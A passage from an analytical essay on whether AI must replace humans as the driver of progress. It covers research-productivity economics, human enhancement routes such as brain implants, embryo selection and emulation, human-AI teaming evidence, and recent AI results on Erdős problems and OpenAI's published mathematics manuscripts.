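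Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from a 23-fold increase in research effort that failed to accelerate growth. The growth of total factor productivity slowed by less than a factor of two. Researchers as a group therefore still achieve somewhat more than half as much growth as they used to, rather than a forty-first.

### The idea production function

Economists describe this pattern with an idea production function. In the form that Bloom and colleagues use, A is the stock of ideas, which we can think of as the level of technology, and S is the number of researchers:

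(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *α* *S* *A*^(−*β*)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology. It rises in proportion to the number of researchers and, if *β* is greater than zero, falls as the stock of ideas grows. If *β* is zero, ideas never get harder to find. The constant *α* sets the scale.

Bloom and colleagues estimate *β* at 3.4 for the whole economy, so each doubling of the level of technology makes the next one per cent of growth about ten times as hard to achieve. For chips *β* is only 0.2, so each doubling makes the same growth about 15 per cent harder. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because chip technology doubled more than twenty times in 43 years.

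If research productivity falls by 5 per cent a year, it halves in about 14 years (ln 2 / 0.05 = 13.9), and research effort has to grow by about 5 per cent a year to hold growth steady. A country that starts with 1,000 researchers needs 2,000 after 14 years, 4,000 after 28 and 32,000 after 70. In their summary, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the United States falls by 5.3 per cent a year, so effort has to double every 13 years.

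The number of researchers cannot keep doubling indefinitely. Roughly one in a hundred American workers is a researcher. If the number of researchers doubled every 13 years and the workforce stayed the same size, every worker would be a researcher in less than ninety years. Charles Jones estimated in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) that more than 80 per cent of recent US growth came from sources that must eventually run out, such as longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research.

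If the number of researchers stopped growing, it might seem that growth would halve every 14 years until nothing was left. But in the equation, research productivity depends on the stock of ideas, not on the date. When progress slows, researchers also use up the easier ideas more slowly. With a constant number of researchers and an initial growth rate *g*, the solution is:

A(*t*) = A(0) × (1 + *β* *g* *t*)^(1/*β*)

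With *β* = 3 and an initial growth rate of 1 per cent a year, technology is 59 per cent more productive after a century, compared with 170 per cent if growth had stayed at 1 per cent. By then growth has slowed to a quarter of one per cent a year, and after a thousand years technology is about three times as productive as at the start. So even if ideas get much harder to find, progress slows but doesn't stop, as long as the number of researchers doesn't shrink.

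### The burden of knowledge

The idea production function doesn't explain why ideas get harder to find. One possibility is that people make the easy discoveries first. Another is that researchers need ever longer training, as Erden described. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that researchers can respond to a growing body of knowledge by studying for longer, which leaves less of their lives for research, or by learning a narrower field, which forces them to work in teams.

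His example of such a team is the one that invented the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who could do it.

Benjamin Jones tested this account on US patents. Between 1975 and 1999 the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technological categories he examined. Among about 56,000 inventors whose birth dates he could find, the age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next, which suggests they were specialising more.

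The age data have some weaknesses. The inventors he could trace were not a random sample, and he counted only those whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, so he could have missed some of the increase. But he also found that teams are larger and inventors more specialised in fields where each patent builds on a longer chain of earlier ones, as we should expect if accumulated knowledge is the cause. The age at first invention hardly differs between fields, which looks like evidence against him, but he explains this by career choice. If one field required many more years of study than another for the same income, fewer people would enter it, so people in fields with more accumulated knowledge specialise more instead of studying longer.

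The burden of knowledge probably accounts for only part of the fall in research productivity. Starting work 0.66 years later each decade shortens an inventor's career by about 1.6 years over 24 years, or 4 per cent of a forty-year career. If a team of 2.33 people in 1999 produced no more than a team of 1.73 had in 1975, output per inventor fell by about a quarter. Together these effects reduce an inventor's output by somewhat less than 30 per cent, whereas research productivity falling by 5 per cent a year would drop by about 70 per cent over the same period. The comparison is rough, since specialists may also miss ideas that someone with broader knowledge would have had, but it suggests that better education would not be enough to restore research productivity.

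### Does slower growth mean fewer ideas?

Critics have asked whether Bloom and colleagues measure ideas at all. Their method counts an idea as a percentage improvement, so a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth by definition. An OECD chapter on the dispute gives the example of US corn yields, which rose from about 100 to 150 bushels per acre between 1980 and 2008, by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels a year, while the amount of agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Annual growth therefore fell from 1.5 to 1 per cent, which by their measure would mean that ideas became harder to find. But if we count bushels, the same amount of research produced about the same improvement every year.

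Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, raises the same question of why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But the choice of benchmark can't explain everything, because they counted new drugs by number, not by percentage growth, and still found a large fall in drugs per unit of effort.

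In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers in that year, even though research can take decades to affect growth. Knowledge also loses value. A wheat variety that resists a fungus, for example, stops being useful once the fungus evolves, so some research only preserves earlier gains. Alston and Pardey therefore question whether less productive researchers caused the slowdown in growth.

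The delay alone would not change the trend much. If research effort grows by 4.3 per cent a year, as it did in the United States, the effort of twenty years ago is always a bit less than half of today's. Using the older figure therefore raises research productivity by about the same factor in every year, and productivity still falls at about the same rate. The loss of old knowledge is a more serious objection because it means researchers may be finding as many ideas as before. But they would still need to do more and more research to keep growth steady, so the outlook for unaided progress is not much better.

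A more direct challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which followed all patenting US firms over 45 years. Using patents to measure ideas, it separated the relationship between research and ideas from the one between ideas and growth, which Bloom and colleagues had combined. On average, patents per unit of R&D increased. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship was fairly steady. However, the growth that remained after accounting for patents declined.

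Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives figures from an earlier version of the study. The average firm's ratio of patents to R&D had risen by 50 per cent since 1977, though the ratio varies so much that we can't be sure it rose at all. Breakthrough patents per dollar of R&D had tripled. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it. The article attributes the slowdown to markets. Innovative firms take customers from less productive ones less than they used to, so good ideas spread more slowly through the economy.

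Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also find that research has not become less effective. In US manufacturing, the effect of a firm's R&D on its productivity rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. They think firms' R&D also becomes obsolete faster than it used to, because rivals overtake it. If so, each firm could get more from its research while the economy as a whole gained little.

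These studies weaken the claim that ideas are running out, but patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because their number also depends on law and business strategy. The United States set up a special appeals court for patents in 1982, which made them easier to defend, and large firms often collect patents to use against competitors. The market explanation also doesn't fit the chip data. Chip designers needed 18 times the effort to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip, a figure that doesn't depend on which firm wins customers.

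Who is right matters a great deal for the argument about AI. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding researchers is the way to speed up growth. If the bottleneck is in markets, people are still finding ideas at a good rate, and more researchers, human or AI, would help less.

### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Citations provide separate evidence. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from −1 to 1 by how later work cited them. A paper scores 1 if later authors cite it but none of the papers it relied on, which suggests it made those papers unnecessary. It scores −1 if they always cite it together with those papers, which means it consolidated existing knowledge. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the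 structure of DNA has a high score. The average score of papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010.

Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that faulty records explain the fall. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing both that paper and its predecessors, so any citation gives the paper a perfect disruptiveness score of 1. Such gaps are more common for older papers. When they removed the papers with no listed references, most of the decline disappeared. They also found that the plotting software had left the perfect scores out of the graphs without warning.

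Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant even without those papers. Alexander Petersen and colleagues had raised another problem in 2024. Reference lists have become longer, so a later author is more likely to cite at least one of a paper's predecessors, even if the paper is just as original as older ones. Some decline probably remains after these corrections, but the 90 per cent figure is unreliable.

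Even in the original study, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same each year while the total number of papers grew enormously, so the study does not show that discovery is ending. This pattern would fit the other evidence that much more effort now yields about as much progress as before.

### More researchers and better institutions

If progress requires more and more researchers, people might be able to find them without building AI researchers. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues followed more than a million Americans from childhood. Children of parents in the top 1 per cent of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Differences in ability, as far as school test scores can measure it, explained less than a third of this gap. Bell and colleagues estimated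 that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families.

The potential in other countries is larger still. In 2018 UNESCO counted about 1,370 researchers per million people worldwide and about 8,000 per million in South Korea. If the whole world matched that rate, it would have nearly six times as many researchers. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) that contestants from low-income countries at the International Mathematical Olympiad later published about a third fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. So some of the talent already exists and mainly needs more opportunity.

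These gains are large, but they can happen only once. If research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady, four times as many researchers would sustain it for 26 years, and six times as many for about 34. Matching South Korea would mean training roughly 50 million more researchers, which would probably take decades. The gains would therefore probably arrive gradually and make the slowdown gentler.

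The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, thinks progress depends less on the number of clever people than on how a society organises its knowledge. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes between knowing how to do something and knowing why it works. Before about 1750, craftsmen often made important inventions without understanding them, and improvements soon petered out because nobody knew what to try next. During what he calls the Industrial Enlightenment, scientific societies, journals and encyclopaedias connected people who understood nature with people who made things. Each group helped the other, and progress sustained itself even though European brains had not changed.

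Mokyr also disputes the idea that easy discoveries run out. Science gives people better instruments, which reveal things nobody could have looked for before. The telescope and the microscope opened new fields, and DNA sequencing has done so more recently. In his metaphor, people have picked the low-hanging fruit but keep building taller ladders. The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* similarly argues that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and over the long run the second effect has generally been stronger.

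History supports Mokyr on how progress began. It is less clear that better institutions could keep it at its present pace. Research productivity has fallen despite better instruments, computers and the Internet. The long-run acceleration also took place while a growing population was supplying more inventors. If present institutions are wasteful, reforms could make research more productive. But doubling research productivity, like doubling the number of researchers, would offset only about 13 years of decline, unless the reforms also slowed the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

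Institutions could matter more for what people work on. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, an essay that applies Mokyr's ideas to AI, argues that scientists' rewards push them towards questions with plenty of data and quick results, and away from questions that might open new fields. If so, part of the fall in research productivity may come from poor choices about what to study, which people could change without AI.

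### A shrinking population

So far the number of researchers has grown or at worst stayed constant. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) asks what happens if the population shrinks. In his model everyone has some chance of producing ideas, so fewer people means fewer new ideas. If the population falls by a fixed percentage each year, the flow of new ideas falls towards zero and income per person approaches a ceiling. He calls this the Empty Planet result, after a book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

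Jones works through a case in which technology initially improves by 1 per cent a year and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. If ideas do not get harder to find, income eventually levels off at about 2.7 times its present level. If they get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, income levels off only 60 to 90 per cent above today's level. With a constant population, income has no ceiling and keeps rising, though more and more slowly. Whether progress ends therefore depends more on whether the population keeps shrinking than on how hard ideas are to find.

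A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. Jones used the United Nations' figures from 2019, which gave 1.8 for the United States and 1.7 for China. In 2024, the United Nations put the United States at about 1.6 and China at about 1.0, with the world as a whole still at 2.25. It expected the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. These projections assume that fertility in countries like China will recover somewhat. If it doesn't, the peak will come sooner.

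A shrinking population could maintain its number of researchers for a long time by moving a larger share of workers into research. If the population shrank by 1 per cent a year, it would halve about every 70 years, so the share of workers in research would have to double over the same period. Starting from one worker in a hundred, this could in principle continue for more than four centuries, though societies would reach practical limits much earlier. Fertility might also recover. Jones mentions that groups with many children could come to make up more of the population, citing ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades.

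The claim that progress would stop without AI is weak, because it requires the population to shrink for centuries without enough people moving into research to make up for it. The claim that progress would not accelerate without AI has good historical support, since a 23-fold increase in research effort did not speed up growth in the United States.

Without AI, progress would probably slow. In the idea production function, the steady growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of research effort divided by *β*. With effort growing at 4.3 per cent a year and *β* at 3.4, this gives about 1.3 per cent a year, close to the actual growth of total factor productivity. If the growth of effort fell to 1 per cent a year, because populations stopped growing and most talented people already had the chance to do research, technology would eventually grow by only 0.3 per cent a year. Productivity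 would then take about 230 years to double instead of 55. The exact numbers depend on a model that the patent studies cast doubt on, but progress would slow in any version where ideas get harder to find and the supply of new researchers runs short.

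## Could people keep pace by enhancing themselves?

The estimate that progress would slow without AI is based on researchers' current abilities. If researchers became more capable, research effort could grow even if their number stayed constant. The replacement argument therefore depends on intelligence amplification being too weak or too slow, which is its unstated assumption (a).

Vinge thought in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, so he expected that improving one would be easier than working out what minds are and then building a machine to match. But engineers have since built capable AI by training large networks on data, without working out what minds are.

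### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons, usually through electrodes in the cortex, and translates it into text, speech or cursor movement. When a paralysed person tries to say a word or move a finger, the muscles don't respond, but the neurons that would have controlled them still fire. Software learns which firing patterns go with which sounds or keys, and a language model then corrects unlikely sequences.

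Elon Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, to let people live in symbiosis with AI. He thinks fingers are too slow a link to computers, and that a faster one would make this possible. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) quotes his promise that within a few years the output of Neuralink's device will far exceed the fastest speech or typing.

The table converts recent results into bits by the method used for the typist.

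| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant for imagined handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant for imagined typing (2026) | 22 | 1.8 |
| UC Davis speech implant, in conversation | 32 | 2.7 |
| Neuralink, imagined movements of ten fingers | 40 | 3.3 |
| Stanford speech implant (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink speech implant (2026) | 75 | 6.3 |
| UC San Francisco speech implant (2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
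| Very good typist | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable spoken narration | 160 | 13 |

The slower devices can be very accurate. The typing implant got 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), and *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) reports that it needed as few as 30 sentences of calibration. The UC Davis implant reached 97.5 per cent accuracy and averaged 32 words a minute over 248 hours of conversation, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Develop Brain-Computer Interface That Turns Inner Thoughts To Speech*.

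Neuralink's figure of 75 words a minute, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong, came mainly from one participant in the first week after surgery. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) points out that the company has published no full paper, so outsiders can't tell whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was given the text in advance. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) relays the company's claim that several participants control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, about the rate of an able-bodied person with a mouse.

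These devices greatly help people who cannot speak or move, but they have only brought their users closer to what healthy people can already do. Zheng and Meister predict that an interface would not take anyone much further. They expect Musk's brain to communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate that a telephone can already handle. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in their study, said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get around this limit.

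Matt Angle of Paradromics, which has an interest in the matter because it is developing a rival implant, has replied to them in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He largely accepts the slow rate, but argues that a device still has to record far more than it sends on, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate of a few characters. He also argues that people want to see and move for themselves, not listen to a description or leave a robot to do everything. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't suggest that an implant would make a healthy scientist think faster. Angle himself considers it unlikely that more sensory input would speed up thought.

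Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits a second, but in sheep. The company played sequences of tones to the animals and used an implant to identify the tones from activity in the auditory cortex. This shows how fast the device can read a brain's response to sound, but not how fast anyone could produce a message.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) is more open to the possibility that the brain contains a faster stream of plans or meanings than has been measured. All the human measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule this out. But a device may also decode things its user doesn't mean to say. The brain may activate several words when the speaker chooses only one, or prepare a movement and then cancel it. Jiang therefore expects the user's own choosing and confirming to become the bottleneck as interfaces improve.

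Even if Musk is right, faster output would hardly speed up discovery, because typing takes up so little of a researcher's time. A very good typist could copy out a scientific paper of 50,000 characters in 83 minutes, so an interface twice as fast would save about 40 minutes on work that may have taken a year.

Faster input might help more if a device could write knowledge directly into the brain. Jiang argues that this won't work for physical skills. A pianist's skill depends on the pianist's hands and on years of correcting errors, so the same pattern of brain activity would not fit someone else. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts into the brain, and nobody has yet shown that one can.

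However, a slow channel may be enough for giving directions. "Find a malaria vaccine" is 22 characters long and takes about two seconds to type. Neuralink's engineers have already built a function that lets a user call up an AI agent through the implant. People could use such a link to set the aims while the machine did the work, but they could also do this with a keyboard.

### Selecting and editing genes

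Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already choose between embryos by their genes. A clinic reads the DNA of several embryos and adds up thousands of small genetic effects into a score for each. The expected gain from picking the highest score is roughly:

gain = *i* × *σ* × √(*R*²/2)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the trait, 15 points for IQ, and *R*² is the share of the variation between people that the score explains. We halve *R*² because siblings differ genetically less than strangers do. The factor *i* is how many standard deviations the highest-scoring embryo is, on average, above the mean of its batch. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain by only about 60%.

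Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points, and the best of a hundred 18.8. They assumed the equivalent of a genetic score that explains half the variation in IQ between people. Ehud Karavani and colleagues found in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that the scores of the time would add only about 2.5 points. In 2024 the Guardian reported that a start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was promising parents a gain of more than six points. With ten embryos, this would require a score that explains about 14 per cent of the variation. Scores also tend to work less well within families, because part of what they pick up in the general population is the effect of upbringing.

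GPT-5 followed GPT-4 after 29 months, and GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5 after 13. At these intervals, 10 to 23 new models would appear in a 25-year human generation. If parents select an embryo today, the child would probably start doing research in the early 2050s, with an advantage of a few IQ points.

But selection doesn't have to match AI to keep progress going. If better scores raised the average IQ of a generation by 10 points, the share of people above 145 would rise about sevenfold, from 1.3 to 10 in a thousand. If this multiplied research effort by seven, it would offset about 37 years of falling research productivity, which is longer than the generation would take to grow up. The next 10 points would raise the share about fivefold and offset another 30 years. This calculation is very generous, because research ability is not the same as IQ, and it requires nearly all parents to use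 in vitro fertilisation. If only one birth in a hundred involved selection, the number of people above 145 would rise by about 6 per cent.

Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a way to select embryos over several generations without waiting for each one to grow up. Biologists would make eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, combine them into new embryos, select among those, and repeat the process in the laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five rounds might raise IQ by up to 65 points. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made out of stem cells but have not done the same with people. The children would also still need about 25 years to grow up and train.

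Editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a court later sent him to prison for it. His edits targeted a single gene, but intelligence depends on thousands. James Lee and colleagues (2018) linked 1,271 genetic variants to how long people stay in education, and the typical variant made a difference of less than two weeks of schooling. An editor would have to identify which variants cause the effect, rather than merely sit near ones that do, and safely change hundreds of them.

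### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

The philosopher David Pearce agrees that changing humanity through its children is slow. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012), he expects the gains to take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. He places his hopes in adults who edit their own genes.

In Pearce's account, people start by changing single genes, then clusters and eventually hundreds at once, with the help of AI that is good at this task but lacks general intelligence. They use genetic data to simulate a change on a computer, adjust it and simulate again. The change makes them more intelligent, so they can design a better one, and the process repeats. This is Good's intelligence explosion with people in place of machines. Pearce calls biological humanity its "driving force", and he expects symbiosis with AI followed by a transformation of people, "not simple replacement".

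Pearce acknowledges the difficulties. Mice with extra copies of a gene called NR2B learn better but also feel more pain. A person who copied the change might add a second one to dull the pain, and each fix could require more. Proper trials would take decades, and Pearce doubts that ethics committees would approve them. He expects enthusiasts to go ahead on their own, with cheap home kits by about 2030. Regulators approved the first treatment using CRISPR gene editing in 2023, for inherited blood disorders, but no gene therapy yet makes people more intelligent.

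The loop also includes a slow testing stage that intelligence does not shorten. Programmers can change software and test it the same day, as Pearce notes, but a new gene has to alter a living brain, and it may take months or years to find out whether the person thinks better. Simulation could remove this wait only if a computer could predict how a genetic change affects thought. That would require something close to a working model of the brain, and by the time one existed, machines would be doing much of the work of discovery.

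Pearce also expects people to stay in charge because he believes that full superintelligence requires consciousness, and that digital computers have made no progress towards it. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious, but the answer may matter little for discovery, since a proof can be valid or a drug effective whether or not the system that found it is conscious.

### Emulated and merged minds

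Whole-brain emulation would copy a mind into a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008): scan a brain in enough detail to see its connections, use software to turn the images into a model of every neuron, and run the model.

Biologists have taken the first step for small brains. They published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986 and that of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and still can't reproduce everything the worm does, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

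If emulation worked, it would remove the limit on thinking speed that other forms of enhancement leave in place. An emulated scientist running a hundred times faster than a brain would think at about 1,000 bits a second, and the owner of the computer could run many copies. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity".

Whether humanity would then still be the main driver depends partly on whether an emulation is the same person as the original. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considers replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job. It is hard to say which replacement would end the person's existence. He is less certain that the person would survive if technicians destroyed the brain to scan it and started the copy afterwards.

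What the emulation wants may matter more for the direction of progress. A copy that keeps its original's aims and loyalties would pursue human ends, at least at first. But ten thousand copies of one physicist would hardly be humanity, even if each was truly that physicist. Vinge also doubted that the aims would last. He thought a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing and might end up with little fellow feeling for the person it had once been. Even in the best future he could imagine, people who chose to stay unenhanced might only appear to be in control.

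In the merger Kurzweil expects, people would keep their biological brains, and tiny devices would connect the cortex to computers that work like extra layers of it. Zheng and Meister's limit might not apply, since their measurements concern what a person exchanges with the world, and the added layers would take part in the thinking itself. No experiment has come close to adding such layers. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicts that merging will multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, in which case nearly all the thinking would happen in the machine part.

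### People and AI in teams

The remaining route, teaming up with computers, needs no surgery. In 1993 Vinge proposed that people and computers enter chess tournaments as teams. Programs could already beat almost all human players, and he wondered whether a person using one could play even better than the program alone.

Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, tried playing with a computer's help in 1998, and tournaments for teams of people and computers followed. In the best-known result, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a 2005 online event against grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to consult and which lines of play to examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a weak player using a computer with a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and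 a strong player using a computer with a worse process.

This advantage did not last, because the programs kept improving and the people advising them did not. By the late 2010s, a person could probably add little of use. Correspondence chess players are still allowed to consult programs, and nearly all games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. Human advice stopped mattering perhaps twenty years after a program could first beat the world champion.

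Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for the same pattern outside chess. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. It depended strongly on which side was stronger:

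| Stronger alone | Combination compared with the stronger side |
|---|---|
| People | better by 0.46 standard deviations |
| AI | worse by 0.54 standard deviations |

Two of the experiments show why. In one, people identified birds correctly in 81 per cent of pictures and the AI in 73 per cent. Together they reached 90 per cent, because people could tell when to trust the AI. In the other, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent. Together they reached only 69 per cent, because people who are bad at a task are often bad at judging when the AI is wrong.

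The combinations did better in tasks where people created something, such as text or images, than in tasks where they made decisions. This is encouraging because research involves a lot of creating, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. The experiments also predate mid-2023, when AI was much weaker.

Later results mostly fit the pattern. In a trial with 50 doctors, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) found that those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, against 74 per cent for those who used conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 90 per cent. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) found a better outcome among 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI produced product ideas as good as those of two-person teams without it. But the study did not test the AI alone, so we can't tell from it whether the people were still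 needed.

Teams of people and AI can do more than people alone, often immediately and at little cost, as long as the people are better than AI at some part of the task and know which part. People may stay useful in science for much longer than they did in chess, because science has no fixed rules or clear winner.

### Keeping up by becoming machines

Genetic enhancement has a better chance of defeating the argument if superintelligence arrives later. If superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, children born from embryos selected today will still be at school. If it takes until 2100, three selected generations could have grown up, and people might by then have kept progress going without it. Progress in AI could also speed up work on genes and emulation, but the better AI becomes at such work, the less it depends on the people it would enhance.

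Implants for healthy people would do little even to delay their falling behind AI, because they speed up a part of research that takes hardly any time. Working with AI has already delayed this, and could keep people involved in most discoveries for years. Only brain emulation or merging with AI could let people match AI's speed indefinitely, because their thinking would move into computers. Machines would then do most of the work and set its pace, consistent with the argument's conclusion, but some of those machines would have begun as people and might still want what people want.

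## How much discovery do AI systems do now?

The third step of the argument is that superintelligent AI replaces people as the main driver of progress. No AI system is superintelligent yet, but several already contribute to research, so we can check how much they do and in which fields.

"AI made a discovery" can mean very different things. It helps to divide research into four parts:

1. choosing the question
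2. proposing an answer
3. carrying out the work
4. judging the result

In a search for a malaria drug, for example, someone decides to work on malaria, suggests a molecule that might kill the parasite, makes and tests it, and decides whether the results are sound and worth pursuing. In mathematics, proposing an answer means having the idea for a proof, carrying out the work means filling in the steps, and judging the result means deciding whether the proof is correct and whether it matters. AI could do any of these parts while people did the others. If it proposed most of the answers and carried out most of the work, it would be the main driver in the sense of doing the work, even if people still chose every question.

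### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

The best evidence comes from mathematics, although an early claim was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, had missed. Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model did find something new, a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

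Companies seldom report how many problems their models failed to solve, so a single success doesn't tell us how often AI succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore gave five models the same 68 problems, which Bloom had chosen from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. He thought a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

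Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the rules and results. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody has to trust the model if the checker works and the formal statement of the problem is right. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only an offline collection of mathematics papers and some standard software.

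GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Epoch then gave it more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. This is less than a junior mathematician in the United States earns in a year, so AI may already be cheaper than people on the problems it can solve. But Epoch tried most of the other 63 problems two to five times without success.

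The score probably understates what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. The proof about distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical English and 1.2 million lines in Lean. But Epoch warns that Erdős problems are not a representative sample of mathematics, and many are unusually easy to state.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of solutions by anyone, with or without AI, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions came from manuscripts OpenAI released that month. We can't compare the 17 with the 2 from the fixed-budget run, because OpenAI used a different model and did not work within Epoch's limits.

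### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If each family answers about one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing for roughly 9 per cent of the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Until it does, outsiders can't check this rate or tell whether the model solved mainly the easier problems.

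A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. OpenAI's repository gives Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results, and people have to check the rest by reading them. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

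Reading the manuscripts is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among the proofs not checked in Lean.

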